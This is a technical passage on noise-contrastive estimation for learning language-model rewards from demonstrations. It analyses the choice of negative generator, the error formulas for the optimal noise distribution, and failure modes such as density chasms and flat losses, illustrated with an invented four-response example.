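Fu and colleagues fixed this by letting the reward depend only on the current state. With two of its legs disabled, a four-legged robot trained on such a reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward and -58.8 for a policy transferred from GAIL. The fix doesn't carry over to text, where the state is everything written so far. That state already records every past action, so restricting the reward to it removes almost nothing. Their proof also requires a chain of shared predecessors linking all states,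 which text lacks because two texts share an immediate predecessor only if they differ in the last token alone.

### Negatives from the model being fitted

AIRL refreshes its negatives as the policy improves. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, contrasts this kind of training with NCE, which learns a density model inside the classifier and keeps its noise source fixed. A GAN learns the generator instead. One can also keep NCE's density model and update the noise.

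Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, considers copying the model after every training step and using the copy as the next noise distribution. Call the model's density $p_m$, and let $\theta$ be its parameters. With $k$ negatives per demonstration, the gradient of the classification objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_d}\big[(1-D)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_m\big] - k\,\mathbb{E}_{p_n}\big[D\,\nabla_\theta\log p_m\big].$$

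Straight after copying, $p_n = p_m$, so the classifier outputs $D = 1/(1+k)$ for every response. The second average becomes a constant times $\sum_y p_m\nabla_\theta\log p_m$. That sum is the gradient of $\sum_y p_m$, which is always 1, so it is zero. What remains is

$$\frac{k}{1+k}\;\mathbb{E}_{p_d}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_m\big].$$

This is the maximum-likelihood gradient multiplied by a constant. For $k=1$ the constant is one half, as Goodfellow found, and for $k=9$ it is 0.9. Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for the constant.

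So the negatives contribute nothing on average and only add random noise to each batch. A developer whose $p_m$ is an ordinary language model would get the same expected update from supervised fine-tuning, without generating any text. The negatives are useful when the model is an unnormalised score, because they estimate the gradient of the missing normalising constant.

The equivalence with maximum likelihood holds only for the first step after each copy. Goodfellow points out that the objective changes with every copy, and that its value always starts at $-2\log 2$ because the model and the noise are identical. The developer therefore can't use the loss to tell whether the model is improving. If they keep training against one frozen copy, the later steps are ordinary NCE steps and no longer follow the maximum-likelihood gradient.

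Goodfellow also worked out how a generator could follow the maximum-likelihood gradient using only its own samples, by weighting each one by $p_d/p_n$, the exponential of the ideal logit. The drawback is that these weights can have high variance. With the base model as the generator, their variance is about 18, nearly all of it due to the rare response A. With the fine-tuned model, it is about 0.14.

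### Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning

Two related papers apply the idea of fresh negatives to language models. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, look for the reward whose best KL-penalised policy makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. For a reward $r$ and a penalty weight $\beta$, that policy is

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

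Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives the gradient of the demonstrations' log-likelihood:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p_d}[\nabla_\theta r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[\nabla_\theta r]\Big).$$

The second term comes from differentiating $\log Z$. Training therefore raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's own responses. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same gradient with $\beta = 1$ for a finite set of demonstrations. A logistic classifier has a gradient of this form at the start of training, with one half in place of $1/\beta$. The classifier keeps the same negatives, but this method has to draw new ones whenever the reward changes.

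If the reward is flexible enough, training ends when $\pi_r = p_d$. Rearranging the formula for the policy then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big(\log p_d(y|x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big) + c(x).$$

The reward no longer depends on the negative generator, but it still isn't a density reward, because the reference policy has taken the generator's place. With $\beta=1$ and the base model as reference, the rewards for the four responses match the base-model column of ratio rewards, up to a constant. With the fine-tuned model as reference, they match the other column. Only a uniform reference, which is equivalent to the entropy bonus in Finn and colleagues' method, leaves $\log p_d$ by itself.

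It is less clear why the resulting policy should beat supervised fine-tuning, since both methods maximise the likelihood of the same demonstrations. Li and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, a uniform reference and one demonstration. Fine-tuning moves all the probability to the demonstrated response. Their method would do the same if they did not cap the reward at $R$. With the cap, each of the other two responses keeps a probability of $1/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, or about 4.5% when $R/\beta = 3$. (The paper's table doubles these two values, so its probabilities add up to more than one.)

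The same doubt applies to their less compute-intensive algorithm, which replaces the reward model with the log ratio of the trained policy to the reference. Its update raises the log probability of a demonstration and lowers that of a response sampled from the policy. When the samples come from the current policy, the second term averages to zero by the identity in Goodfellow's proof, which leaves the fine-tuning gradient. A systematic gain over fine-tuning therefore has to come from something else in the implementation. Li and colleagues reuse samples from an older copy of the policy, and they pass the difference between the demonstration's and the sample's log ratios through a log-sigmoid loss, which weights some pairs more than others. Both changes stop the second term from averaging to zero.

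Li and colleagues' method seems to produce a small gain. With the best of several sampling schedules, it raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03. Two rounds of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), an earlier method that they show is a special case of theirs, reached 61.02. In a separate test, they trained only on the preferred responses from a preference dataset. Fine-tuning gave the rejected responses a higher probability than the preferred ones, while both of their algorithms did the opposite.

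Zeng and colleagues train a separate reward model with the pairwise loss, using samples from the current policy $\pi_k$ as negatives. At the optimum of this loss, the reward is $\log p_d - \log \pi_k$ plus a constant for each prompt. The negative generator therefore does not cancel, and the reward depends on which round the negatives came from.

Their algorithm would then oscillate between $p_d$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ if every step reached its optimum. If the first negatives come from $p_{\text{ref}}$, the next policy is exactly $p_d$. The reward learned against that policy is constant, so the policy after it is $p_{\text{ref}}$ again. Penalising distance from the previous policy instead of a fixed reference would prevent this. Real training stops well short of these optima, and the policy in their experiments was still improving in the second round.

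In those experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter model and the UltraChat dialogue dataset, the benchmark average rose from 60.03 to 62.76 after two rounds, while SPIN finished at 59.84. On summarisation, a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against the larger model that wrote its demonstrations rose from 24% to 33%. The larger model had been trained using human preference labels, so the demonstrations already contained some of the information in those labels.

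Zeng and colleagues also tested the dialogue reward on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Average accuracy rose from 55.9% for the starting model to 69.8% after two rounds, and ordinary chat improved most. But accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

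## Which noise distribution gives the most accurate estimate

With enough data, a developer who subtracts the known $\log p_n$ gets the same density reward whichever model wrote the negatives. But with only a few thousand examples, some negative generators give a much noisier estimate than others. Statisticians have a formula for this error, and the best noise distribution is the $p_n$ that minimises it.

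### The error formula

For a single fixed prompt, we can drop $x$ and write $p_d(y)$ and $p_n(y)$. There are $n_d$ demonstrations and $n_n = k\,n_d$ negatives. The density model has parameters $\theta$ and equals $p_d$ exactly at the true value $\theta^*$.

The formula has two ingredients. One is the Fisher score, $g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$ at $\theta^*$, a vector with one entry per parameter. It is large for responses whose probability would change a lot if the parameters moved slightly. The other is the ideal classifier's probability that a response is a negative:

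$$w(y) = \frac{k\,p_n(y)}{p_d(y) + k\,p_n(y)}.$$

Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove in their 2012 paper that, for large samples, the error in the estimated parameters is roughly normal with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma/n_d$, where

$$\Sigma = I^{-1} - \Big(1+\frac{1}{k}\Big)\, I^{-1} m\, m^{\top} I^{-1}, \qquad m = \mathbb{E}_{p_d}[w\,g], \qquad I = \mathbb{E}_{p_d}[w\,g\,g^{\top}].$$

So $m$ is a weighted average of the Fisher score and $I$ a weighted average of its products. The mean squared error adds up the variances of all the parameters, which gives $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n_d$. Chehab and colleagues restate this in 2022 in terms of the total number of samples, $T = n_d + n_n$, so the factor $1/n_d$ becomes $(k+1)/T$. (Their first equation prints the classifier as the sigmoid of the density ratio. It should be the sigmoid of the ratio's logarithm.)

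A demonstration that the classifier identifies with near certainty has a weight $w$ close to zero, so it contributes almost nothing to $I$. In the four-response example with equal numbers of demonstrations and negatives, a demonstration of response A has a weight of 0.03 against base-model negatives and 0.43 against fine-tuned-model negatives. Six in ten demonstrations are of response A, so using base-model negatives loses much of the information in the data.

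### Noise that matches the data

The usual benchmark is the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest error an unbiased estimator can have. It equals $\operatorname{tr}(I_F^{-1})/n_d$, where $I_F = \mathbb{E}_{p_d}[g\,g^{\top}]$ is the Fisher information. Maximum likelihood reaches this bound in large samples if the model's probabilities always add up to one.

Now let the noise have the same distribution as the data. The weight is then $k/(1+k)$ for every response. The Fisher score of a normalised model averages to zero under $p_d$, so $m$ vanishes, and $I$ is $I_F$ multiplied by $k/(1+k)$. What remains is

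$$\Sigma = \Big(1+\frac{1}{k}\Big) I_F^{-1}.$$

With one negative per demonstration, the error is twice the Cramér–Rao bound, and with ten it is 1.1 times the bound. *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (Pihlaja, Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) attributes the factor of two to the estimator's use of two samples of equal size, which contribute equally to the error.

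This is a good result for data-like noise, which also makes sense intuitively. If the noise is very different from the data, the classifier can succeed without learning much about the data's structure. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give this intuition but call it only partly justified, because a reasonable error isn't necessarily the smallest one. They found it difficult to minimise the error over $p_n$ and did not pursue it further.

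### Why matching the data is not optimal

The minimisation becomes easy when there are many negatives. For large $k$, the weight is approximately $1 - p_d/(k\,p_n)$. Putting this into the error formula and dropping terms that shrink faster than $1/k$ gives

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\operatorname{tr}(I_F^{-1})}{n_d} + \frac{1}{n_n}\sum_y \frac{p_d(y)^2\,\|I_F^{-1}g(y)\|^2}{p_n(y)}.$$

The first term comes from having a limited number of demonstrations, and no choice of noise can change it. The second comes from having a limited number of negatives. We want the $p_n$ that makes the sum smallest while adding up to one. Setting the derivative for each response equal to the same constant (the Lagrange multiplier) gives

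$$p_n^{\text{opt}}(y) \propto p_d(y)\,\|I_F^{-1}g(y)\|.$$

The best noise distribution is therefore the data distribution reweighted towards responses that carry more information about the parameters. Responses whose probability hardly depends on the parameters should make up few of the negatives, even if they are common in the data.

Pihlaja and colleagues had already found this distribution for a related estimator based on importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to compute averages under another. Chehab and colleagues showed that it is also best for NCE with many negatives. They calculated that using data-like noise instead increases the error by the variance of $\|I_F^{-1}g(y)\|$ over the data, divided by the number of negatives. The increase is zero only if that norm is the same for every response.

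This version minimises the error in the parameters, so it depends on their units. Rescaling one parameter changes the best noise, which makes little sense for a neural network whose individual weights have no meaning. The second version in the 2022 paper minimises the expected KL divergence from $p_d$ to the fitted model, which is about $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma I_F)/(2n_d)$. The same steps then give

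$$p_n^{\text{opt}}(y) \propto p_d(y)\,\|I_F^{-1/2}g(y)\|.$$

The squared norm is now $g^{\top}I_F^{-1}g$, which stays the same however the statistician writes the parameters. With a single parameter the two versions agree.

Chehab and colleagues claim that both formulas also hold when the noise is very close to the data, for any $k$. This claim needs more caution because their derivation keeps only first-order changes in the error. These give the direction to move the noise away from $p_d$ but not the distance. The distribution they arrive at is often far from $p_d$, even though the derivation assumes the two are close. We can safely conclude that small shifts towards high-scoring responses reduce the error, so $p_d$ itself isn't optimal.

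### Gaussian examples

The 2022 paper tests these results on Gaussian data with one unknown parameter. Suppose that parameter is the mean, its true value is 0, and the variance is 1. The bell curve is flat at its centre, so moving the mean slightly doesn't change the density there, and the Fisher score is zero. With many negatives, the best noise density is proportional to $p_d(x)\,|x|$, which is zero at the centre and peaks at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$.

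For zero-mean Gaussian data with unknown variance $\theta$, the best noise distribution is proportional to $p_d(x)\,|x^2 - \theta|$. This distribution is not Gaussian. It has three humps, separated by zeros one standard deviation either side of the mean.

Chehab and colleagues also asked which noise is best when it must come from the same family of distributions as the data, with equal numbers of data points and negatives. For estimating the variance, the best noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. For estimating the mean, it is centred a fixed distance to one side of the true mean, and either side works equally well. For estimating the correlation between two variables, the best noise is uncorrelated when the data are uncorrelated, and negatively correlated when the data have a weak positive correlation.

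At the other extreme, where negatives are very scarce, the best noise appears to be concentrated at one or two points. For a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, all the noise should be at either $\sqrt{2}$ or $-\sqrt{2}$ if the mean is unknown, and at $\sqrt{5}$, $-\sqrt{5}$ or any mixture of the two if the variance is unknown. Chehab and colleagues call this a conjecture because the argument takes several heuristic steps. Such noise also violates the consistency proof's requirement that $p_n$ be positive wherever $p_d$ is. Their numerical search, which divided the line into bins and optimised the noise in each, did find noise concentrated at these points.

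With equal numbers of data and noise samples, the search found shapes resembling both extremes. The many-negatives formula gave a lower error than data-like noise at every plotted proportion of noise, so it is useful outside the limit in which it was derived.

These strange shapes bring only a modest improvement. According to the error formula, the best noise for estimating an unknown mean removes about 36% of the error due to the negatives. With ten negatives per data point, the total error falls from 1.10 times the Cramér–Rao bound to about 1.06 times for the mean and about 1.05 times for the variance. In *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning*, an extended version of the earlier work, Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2023) concede that the gain can be modest and that the best noise may be hard to sample from.

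### When matching the data is optimal

The 2023 paper also identifies a problem for which data-like noise is best. Suppose the statistician knows the relative probabilities of all outcomes and lacks only the constant that makes them add up to one. Raising the log of that constant lowers every log probability by the same amount, so its Fisher score is $-1$ everywhere. Every outcome is therefore equally informative, so the best noise has no tilt toward particular outcomes.

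In the four-response example, with 1,000 samples of each class, the standard error of the log constant is 0.067 using base-model negatives and 0.010 using fine-tuned-model negatives. If the negatives come from the demonstration distribution and its density is known, the error is exactly zero, because every response has the same ratio of unnormalised probability to noise probability, and that ratio is the missing constant.

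Demonstration-like negatives are ideal for estimating this constant, but a reward rarely needs it. The constant shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, so it doesn't affect best-of-N selection.

The other parameters are usually unknown too. When Chehab and colleagues estimated the constant together with a Gaussian's mean or variance, the best noise distribution with many negatives was closer to the data distribution than when they estimated the constant alone, but it still didn't match it.

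### The best noise in the four-response example

The numbers in this part come from applying the formulas to the invented probabilities, and none of them appear in the papers.

Let the model give the four responses any probabilities that add up to one. For such a model, $g^{\top}I_F^{-1}g$ works out as $(1-p_d)/p_d$. Multiplying its square root by $p_d$ gives the best noise for KL error:

$$p_n^{\text{opt}}(y) \propto \sqrt{p_d(y)\,\big(1-p_d(y)\big)}.$$

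For responses A to D, this is about 0.37, 0.34, 0.21 and 0.07. It is flatter than the demonstration distribution (0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.01) and fairly close to the fine-tuned model (0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05). The closeness is a coincidence of the invented numbers. A fine-tuned model is often less concentrated on the demonstrator's favourite responses than the demonstrator is, but it need not follow a square-root rule.

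A reward classifier can give each response any score, so its probabilities don't have to add up to one. The normalizing constant is then another unknown, and the best noise is proportional to $\sqrt{p_d}$, or 0.45, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.06. This holds at any $k$ when the scores are unconstrained. The table compares the resulting error with that of maximum likelihood on the same demonstrations, using the version of KL divergence that allows for totals other than one.

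| Source of negatives | Error, 1 negative per demonstration | Error, 10 negatives per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Best noise for free scores | 1.66 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.66 | 1.07 |
| Demonstration distribution | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| Every response equally likely | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| Base model | 12.07 | 2.11 |

The first four rows hardly differ once there are ten negatives per demonstration. The base model gives a much less accurate estimate, mainly because it writes A only 2% of the time. A developer estimating a density reward therefore gains a lot from avoiding noise that is very unlike the demonstrations, but almost nothing from refining the noise further.

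Uniform noise ties with the demonstration distribution for any fixed list of responses, but it still isn't a sensible choice for text. A random string of tokens would almost never be something a demonstrator might write, so no realistic sample would be large enough for these formulas to apply.

### How many negatives to use

Pihlaja and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of demonstrations, adding noise samples always reduces the large-sample error. Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that the choice of noise distribution stops mattering as $k$ grows without limit, and that for a normalised model the error falls to the Cramér–Rao bound. They therefore advise using as many noise samples as possible.

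The less the noise resembles the data, the more negatives per demonstration are needed before the choice of noise stops mattering. The weight $w$ is close to 1 only when $k$ is much larger than $p_d/p_n$, which is 30 for response A and the base model. In the example, reducing the negatives' share of the error to a tenth of the demonstrations' share takes about 7 negatives per demonstration from the fine-tuned model, or about 110 from the base model.

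Long responses make this far worse. If a demonstration's log-probability is higher under $p_d$ than under the base model by 0.1 nats per token, then over 300 tokens the probability ratio is $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. No developer can generate enough negatives to reach the limit in which the choice of noise doesn't matter.

Chehab and colleagues consider a different case, where data are plentiful but computing time limits the total number of samples. Adding a negative then means giving up a data point. With data-like noise, the error is proportional to $(k+1)^2/k$, which is smallest at $k=1$. Using ten negatives per data point about triples it. For other noise distributions, an even split is generally not best, and in their Gaussian experiments the best share of noise was typically below 50%.

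In the example with free scores, the best split is about 0.8 negatives per demonstration for the fine-tuned model and 3.3 for the base model. When the noise matches the data poorly, a larger share of the budget should go to negatives.

Most developers who learn rewards this way are closer to the first situation, because their demonstrations come from experts, while a model can generate negatives overnight. The fixed-budget result would matter more if a stronger model could write the demonstrations cheaply.

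### Getting more from the same negatives

The error depends on the loss as well as the noise. According to the 2023 paper by Chehab and colleagues, Uehara, Matsuda and Komaki proved that the logistic loss has the smallest large-sample error in a broad family of classification losses, for any noise distribution and any $k$. Xiao and colleagues' alternatives, such as the exponential loss, estimate the same log ratio but can't achieve a smaller large-sample error.

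The logistic loss also compares well with Monte Carlo maximum likelihood, which uses noise samples to approximate the normalising constant and then maximises the likelihood. Riou-Durand and Chopin (2018), in *Noise contrastive estimation: asymptotics, comparison with MC-MLE*, show that when the noise samples are independent, NCE always has the smaller large-sample variance for the same computing budget. The difference matters less as the number of noise samples, $n_n$, grows. With the data held fixed, both estimates approach the maximum-likelihood estimate at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n_n}$, while the gap between them shrinks faster, at $1/n_n$.

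Uehara, Matsuda and Komaki (2018), in *Analysis of Noise Contrastive Estimation from the Perspective of Asymptotic Variance*, fit a density to the noise samples and use it in place of the true noise density. Surprisingly, this reduces the variance of the final estimate, even though the true density is known.

In the four-response example, suppose that 25 of 1,000 base-model negatives are As, when the expected number is 20. The classifier then underestimates the ratio at A, because A is overrepresented among the negatives. Adding the true $\log 0.02$ leaves that error in the density estimate, while adding the observed $\log 0.025$ cancels it exactly. The estimate then equals the share of As among the demonstrations, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. For text, the equivalent is refitting a copy of the negative generator to its own samples, which is a lot of work for a correction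 that helps only with the density reward.

*Unified estimation framework for unnormalized models with statistical efficiency* (Uehara, Kanamori and colleagues, 2019) constructs estimators that reach full statistical efficiency, including one based on NCE. According to Chehab and colleagues, the NCE-based estimator first fits a density to the data, then uses the same data as the noise sample. The data distribution then becomes the best noise, but the preliminary density estimate has to be accurate enough for its own error not to matter, and anyone who had such an estimate for text would have little need for a classifier.

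### What the results assume

All of these formulas assume that some parameter setting reproduces $p_d$ exactly. If none does, the noise affects the value the estimate converges to as well as its variance, and the formulas don't account for the first effect. A small reward classifier on a few features almost certainly can't reproduce $p_d$ exactly, and a language model may not be able to either.

The formulas also apply to large samples. In the four-response example, a large sample contains each response many times. Long texts almost never repeat, so a real classifier has to generalise from features that responses share. The theory still applies to that classifier's parameters, but nobody can find the best noise by listing all the responses.

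The many-negatives formula, which holds the noise distribution fixed while $k$ grows, has an exception even in its own setting. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the noise always produces the second. If the model's two probabilities must add up to one, NCE's estimate for the second response is its exact frequency among the demonstrations. This equals the maximum likelihood estimate for any $k$, so it is more accurate than the estimate from the half-and-half noise that the formula gives. The noise never needs to produce the first response because the constraint gives that response the remaining probability. A classifier with free scores has no such constraint, so its logit for the first response has no upper limit.

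A more basic difficulty is that the best noise depends on $p_d$, which is unknown, and on the Fisher score at the true parameters. Pihlaja and colleagues considered the best noise unattractive in practice for this reason and preferred simple noise such as a Gaussian. In 2023, Chehab and colleagues suggested that noise designed to match the data distribution is probably close to the best available in practice. They also connect their formula to "hard negatives", examples that produce a large gradient in the classifier, and propose that the ideal hard negatives would be data points that produce such a gradient. By this advice, the fine-tuned model would be a better negative generator than the base model for a density reward.

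### Accuracy when the reward is the ratio

Most developers use the whole logit as the reward, and for them the comparison is different. For a free score, the large-sample variance of the estimated log ratio at response $y$ has one part from each sample:

$$\frac{1-p_d(y)}{n_d\,p_d(y)} + \frac{1-p_n(y)}{n_n\,p_n(y)}.$$

With 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 negatives, the rewards in the four-response example have these standard errors:

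| Response | Ratio reward, base-model negatives | Standard error | Ratio reward, fine-tuned-model negatives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.40 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| B | 1.32 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| C | -0.80 | 0.12 | -0.80 | 0.12 |
| D | -4.25 | 0.32 | -1.61 | 0.34 |

The error at A is five times larger with base-model negatives, because only about 20 of them are As, compared with about 450 of the fine-tuned model's negatives. The fine-tuned model's negatives give a slightly larger error at D, but the choice of negatives makes little difference there because most of the uncertainty comes from the demonstrations, which contain only about ten Ds.

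Adding the known $\log p_n$ to get the density reward leaves these standard errors unchanged, so the fine-tuned model's smaller error at A is a real advantage for estimating that reward. The two ratio rewards, however, are different quantities, so a smaller error is no reason to prefer one to the other. For example, negatives from the demonstration distribution itself would give A a standard error of only 0.04, but the true ratio reward would be zero for every response.

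The reward learned with base-model negatives can be more precise relative to its size. It is 2.08 higher for A than for B, with a standard error of 0.26, so the difference is eight standard errors. With fine-tuned-model negatives, the difference is 0.29 with a standard error of 0.10, or just under three standard errors. A developer would need about eight times as many demonstrations and negatives to establish the smaller difference equally firmly. Since A and B are both correct, the extra data would only help measure the demonstrator's style.

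## What goes wrong when negatives are far from the demonstrations

The standard errors in the previous section rely on every response appearing many times in both samples. This fails when the negatives are far from the demonstrations, and the reward can then go wrong for three reasons. First, the negative generator may be unable to produce some of the demonstrated responses, which is a coverage problem. Second, it may produce them so rarely that no realistic sample contains one. Third, the training loss may be so flat that an optimiser can't reach its minimum even with unlimited data. Extra negatives help only with the second problem, and a better optimiser helps only with the third.

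### Responses the negative generator never writes

The ideal logit is infinite for a response that the demonstrator sometimes writes but the negative generator never does. Nucleus sampling, a common way of generating text, can exclude responses that the demonstrator writes. It keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. If each response in the four-response example is a single token, the base model's probabilities of 0.70 for D and 0.20 for C reach that threshold, so the negatives never include the correct answers, A and B. Their ideal rewards are therefore infinite, and the loss keeps falling as long as training raises their logits.

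In practice something stops the growth, such as a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the square of each response's logit. With $\lambda = 0.01$, A settles at 2.96 and B at 2.43. With $\lambda = 0.001$, they settle at 4.82 and 4.24. The data are the same in both cases, so the penalty determines the size of the rewards. The gap between A and B is also wrong, at 0.53 or 0.58 instead of the 2.08 that untruncated sampling would give.

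*Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) calls this kind of problem a "support chasm", meaning that the regions where the two densities are positive barely overlap. For text, an easy fix is to sample negatives from the model's full distribution.

Another option is to estimate a quantity that can't become infinite. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) divides $p_d$ by the average of the two distributions instead of by $p_n$, which gives a ratio that can't exceed 2. With equal numbers of demonstrations and negatives, this ratio is twice the classifier's probability $D$, so anyone who uses $D$ as the reward is already using it. The drawback is that large differences disappear, since log ratios of 10 and 100 both give almost exactly 2.

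### The density chasm

Even with 100 negatives sampled from the base model without truncation, there is a 13% chance that none is an A, and the classifier then has the same problem as with nucleus sampling. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls the general problem the density chasm. When two distributions are far enough apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly while estimating their ratio badly.

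They demonstrate this with two Gaussians centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. The log ratio is quadratic in $x$, so they give the classifier that form, with one unknown parameter for the curvature, and find its best value by grid search. Because the model is correct and the optimisation is trivial, any error must come from the sample. Even with 10,000 samples, the estimate is far from the truth.

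This happens because the two samples don't overlap. Among 10,000 draws from the broad Gaussian, the one nearest to zero is typically about 0.0001 away, more than 100 standard deviations of the narrow Gaussian. A model whose curvature is 100 times too small still classifies every sample correctly with near certainty, so the loss can hardly distinguish that curvature from the true one.

Rhodes and colleagues found that more data helps very slowly, with the error falling only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. Across their experiments, classifiers tended to fail once the KL divergence passed about 20 nats. This threshold is rough, since the divergence from the narrow Gaussian to the broad one is only about 13 nats.

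A neural network has many more ways to separate the demonstrations from the negatives. As Chehab and colleagues explain, the NCE gradient weights each example by how badly the classifier gets it wrong, so perfectly classified examples contribute nothing to training. If the network separates the two sets completely, doubling every logit lowers the loss. The final size of the logits then depends on the penalty on large weights, the learning rate and when the developer stops training.

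McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on any method that uses $N$ samples from $p_n$ to compute a lower bound on the KL divergence from $p_d$ to $p_n$. If the bound holds with high confidence whatever the distributions are, its value can almost never exceed $\ln N$, even if the method has complete knowledge of $p_d$.

The proof uses an altered generator that draws from $p_d$ with probability $1/N$ and from $p_n$ otherwise. The divergence from $p_d$ to this altered generator is at most $\ln N$. But at least a quarter of the time, $N$ samples from it contain no draws from $p_d$ and look just like samples from $p_n$. A method that is reliable for the altered generator therefore can't give an estimate above $\ln N$ for the original. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit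 for methods that have only samples from both distributions.

With a million negatives, the limit is 13.8 nats. A classifier can output larger logits, and some may be right because a network can generalise well from the cases it has seen, but the sample cannot confirm them.

### When the loss is too flat

Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, asked whether distant noise would still cause problems with infinite samples. They took the data and the noise to be one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 and means a distance $R$ apart. The model has to learn the data's mean and the normalising constant. Failure is more worrying here because the estimation problem is so simple.

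Training starts with the model equal to the noise, where the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. At the correct answer, the loss is within a factor of two of $e^{-R^2/8}$. The KL divergence between these Gaussians is $R^2/2$. At $R = 10$, the divergence is 50 nats and the minimum loss is a few millionths. The curvature near the minimum shrinks at a similar rate as $R$ grows.

Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with ordinary step sizes then needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in $R^2$. To get close to the minimum, it has to cross a surrounding ring where the gradient is exponentially small, so each step covers almost no distance. Newton's method, which uses curvature to choose its steps, is also slow under the standard rule for choosing a safe step size. The curvature varies so much between the start and the minimum that this rule gives an exponentially small step size.

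Their remedy has two parts. Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its own length, so that every step covers the same distance however flat the loss is. For the two Gaussians this is enough to reduce the number of steps to at most a polynomial in $R$. For other distributions it also matters how evenly the loss curves in different directions, and Liu and colleagues could not show that the logistic loss behaves well in this respect. They therefore replace it with an exponential loss. If $f$ is the logit without the term for the class ratio, training minimises

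$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_d}\big[e^{-f/2}\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_n}\big[e^{f/2}\big].$$

The minimum is still at $f = \log(p_d/p_n)$. With both changes, optimization is guaranteed to take a polynomial number of steps if the data and noise distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the Gaussians, and that family satisfies some regularity conditions.

In experiments, normalised gradient descent did much better than ordinary gradient descent after 100 updates on Gaussians in 1 and 16 dimensions, and after 2,000 updates on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. However, Liu and colleagues warn that the exponential loss can be numerically unstable when the distributions are far apart. Its large-sample error is also no smaller than that of the logistic loss, as the previous section explained.

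It is unclear how much flatness matters for reward classifiers. The theorems cover gradient descent and Newton's method with standard step sizes, and Liu and colleagues say that a better schedule or algorithm might succeed. Most developers train neural networks with Adam, which rescales gradients. But a better optimiser doesn't solve the sampling problem. When the two samples are completely separable, it only makes the logits grow faster.

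### Noise that matches only the averages

Bringing the negatives closer by matching them to the demonstrations on a few summary statistics can fail badly, as Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2022) show in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE*. Their noise is a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, and their data have the same mean and covariance. The coordinates of the data are independent, each with a density proportional to $e^{-x^4/\sigma^4}$, which has a single peak like the Gaussian, but a flatter top and thinner tails.

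They prove that the curvature of the NCE loss at the true parameters is exponentially small in $d$. Sampling error is then a problem too, because small random changes in a flat loss can move its minimum a long way. With $n$ samples of each kind, the mean squared error for large $n$ is

$$\frac{e^{\Omega(d)}}{n},$$

where $\Omega(d)$ stands for something that grows at least in proportion to $d$. No optimiser can fix this, because the error belongs to the exact minimum of the sample loss.

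The cause is a small mismatch in each coordinate that compounds across coordinates. Lee and colleagues measure overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, the integral of $\sqrt{p_d p_n}$, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The coefficient is 0.9905 for one coordinate, but for 1,000 coordinates it falls to $0.9905^{1000}$, or about 0.00007.

The theorem covers one particular choice of data and noise, so it doesn't show that every language model will behave this way. But it gives a reason to doubt that negatives are close enough to the demonstrations just because they match them in length, format and topic.

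### How the gap grows with the length of a text

Mismatches add up in text too. The KL divergence between two distributions over responses is the sum of the divergences between their next-token predictions, averaged over text that the demonstrator wrote:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_d\,\|\,p_n) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_d}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_n(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

If the divergence averages 0.5 nats per token, it totals 100 nats over a 200-token response. Under McAllester and Stratos's limit, confirming a divergence that large would take at least $e^{100}$ negatives, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. With a million negatives, the most that can be confirmed is 13.8 nats, or about 0.07 nats per token at this length.

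In the four-response example, the divergence from the demonstrations is 2.32 nats to the base model and 0.085 nats to the fine-tuned model, and neither would cause trouble. If a prompt instead contained ten independent questions, each with these four possible responses, the divergences would be 23.2 and 0.85 nats. An ideal classifier would then be right more than 99.9% of the time with negatives from the base model, but at most about 81% of the time with negatives from the fine-tuned model.

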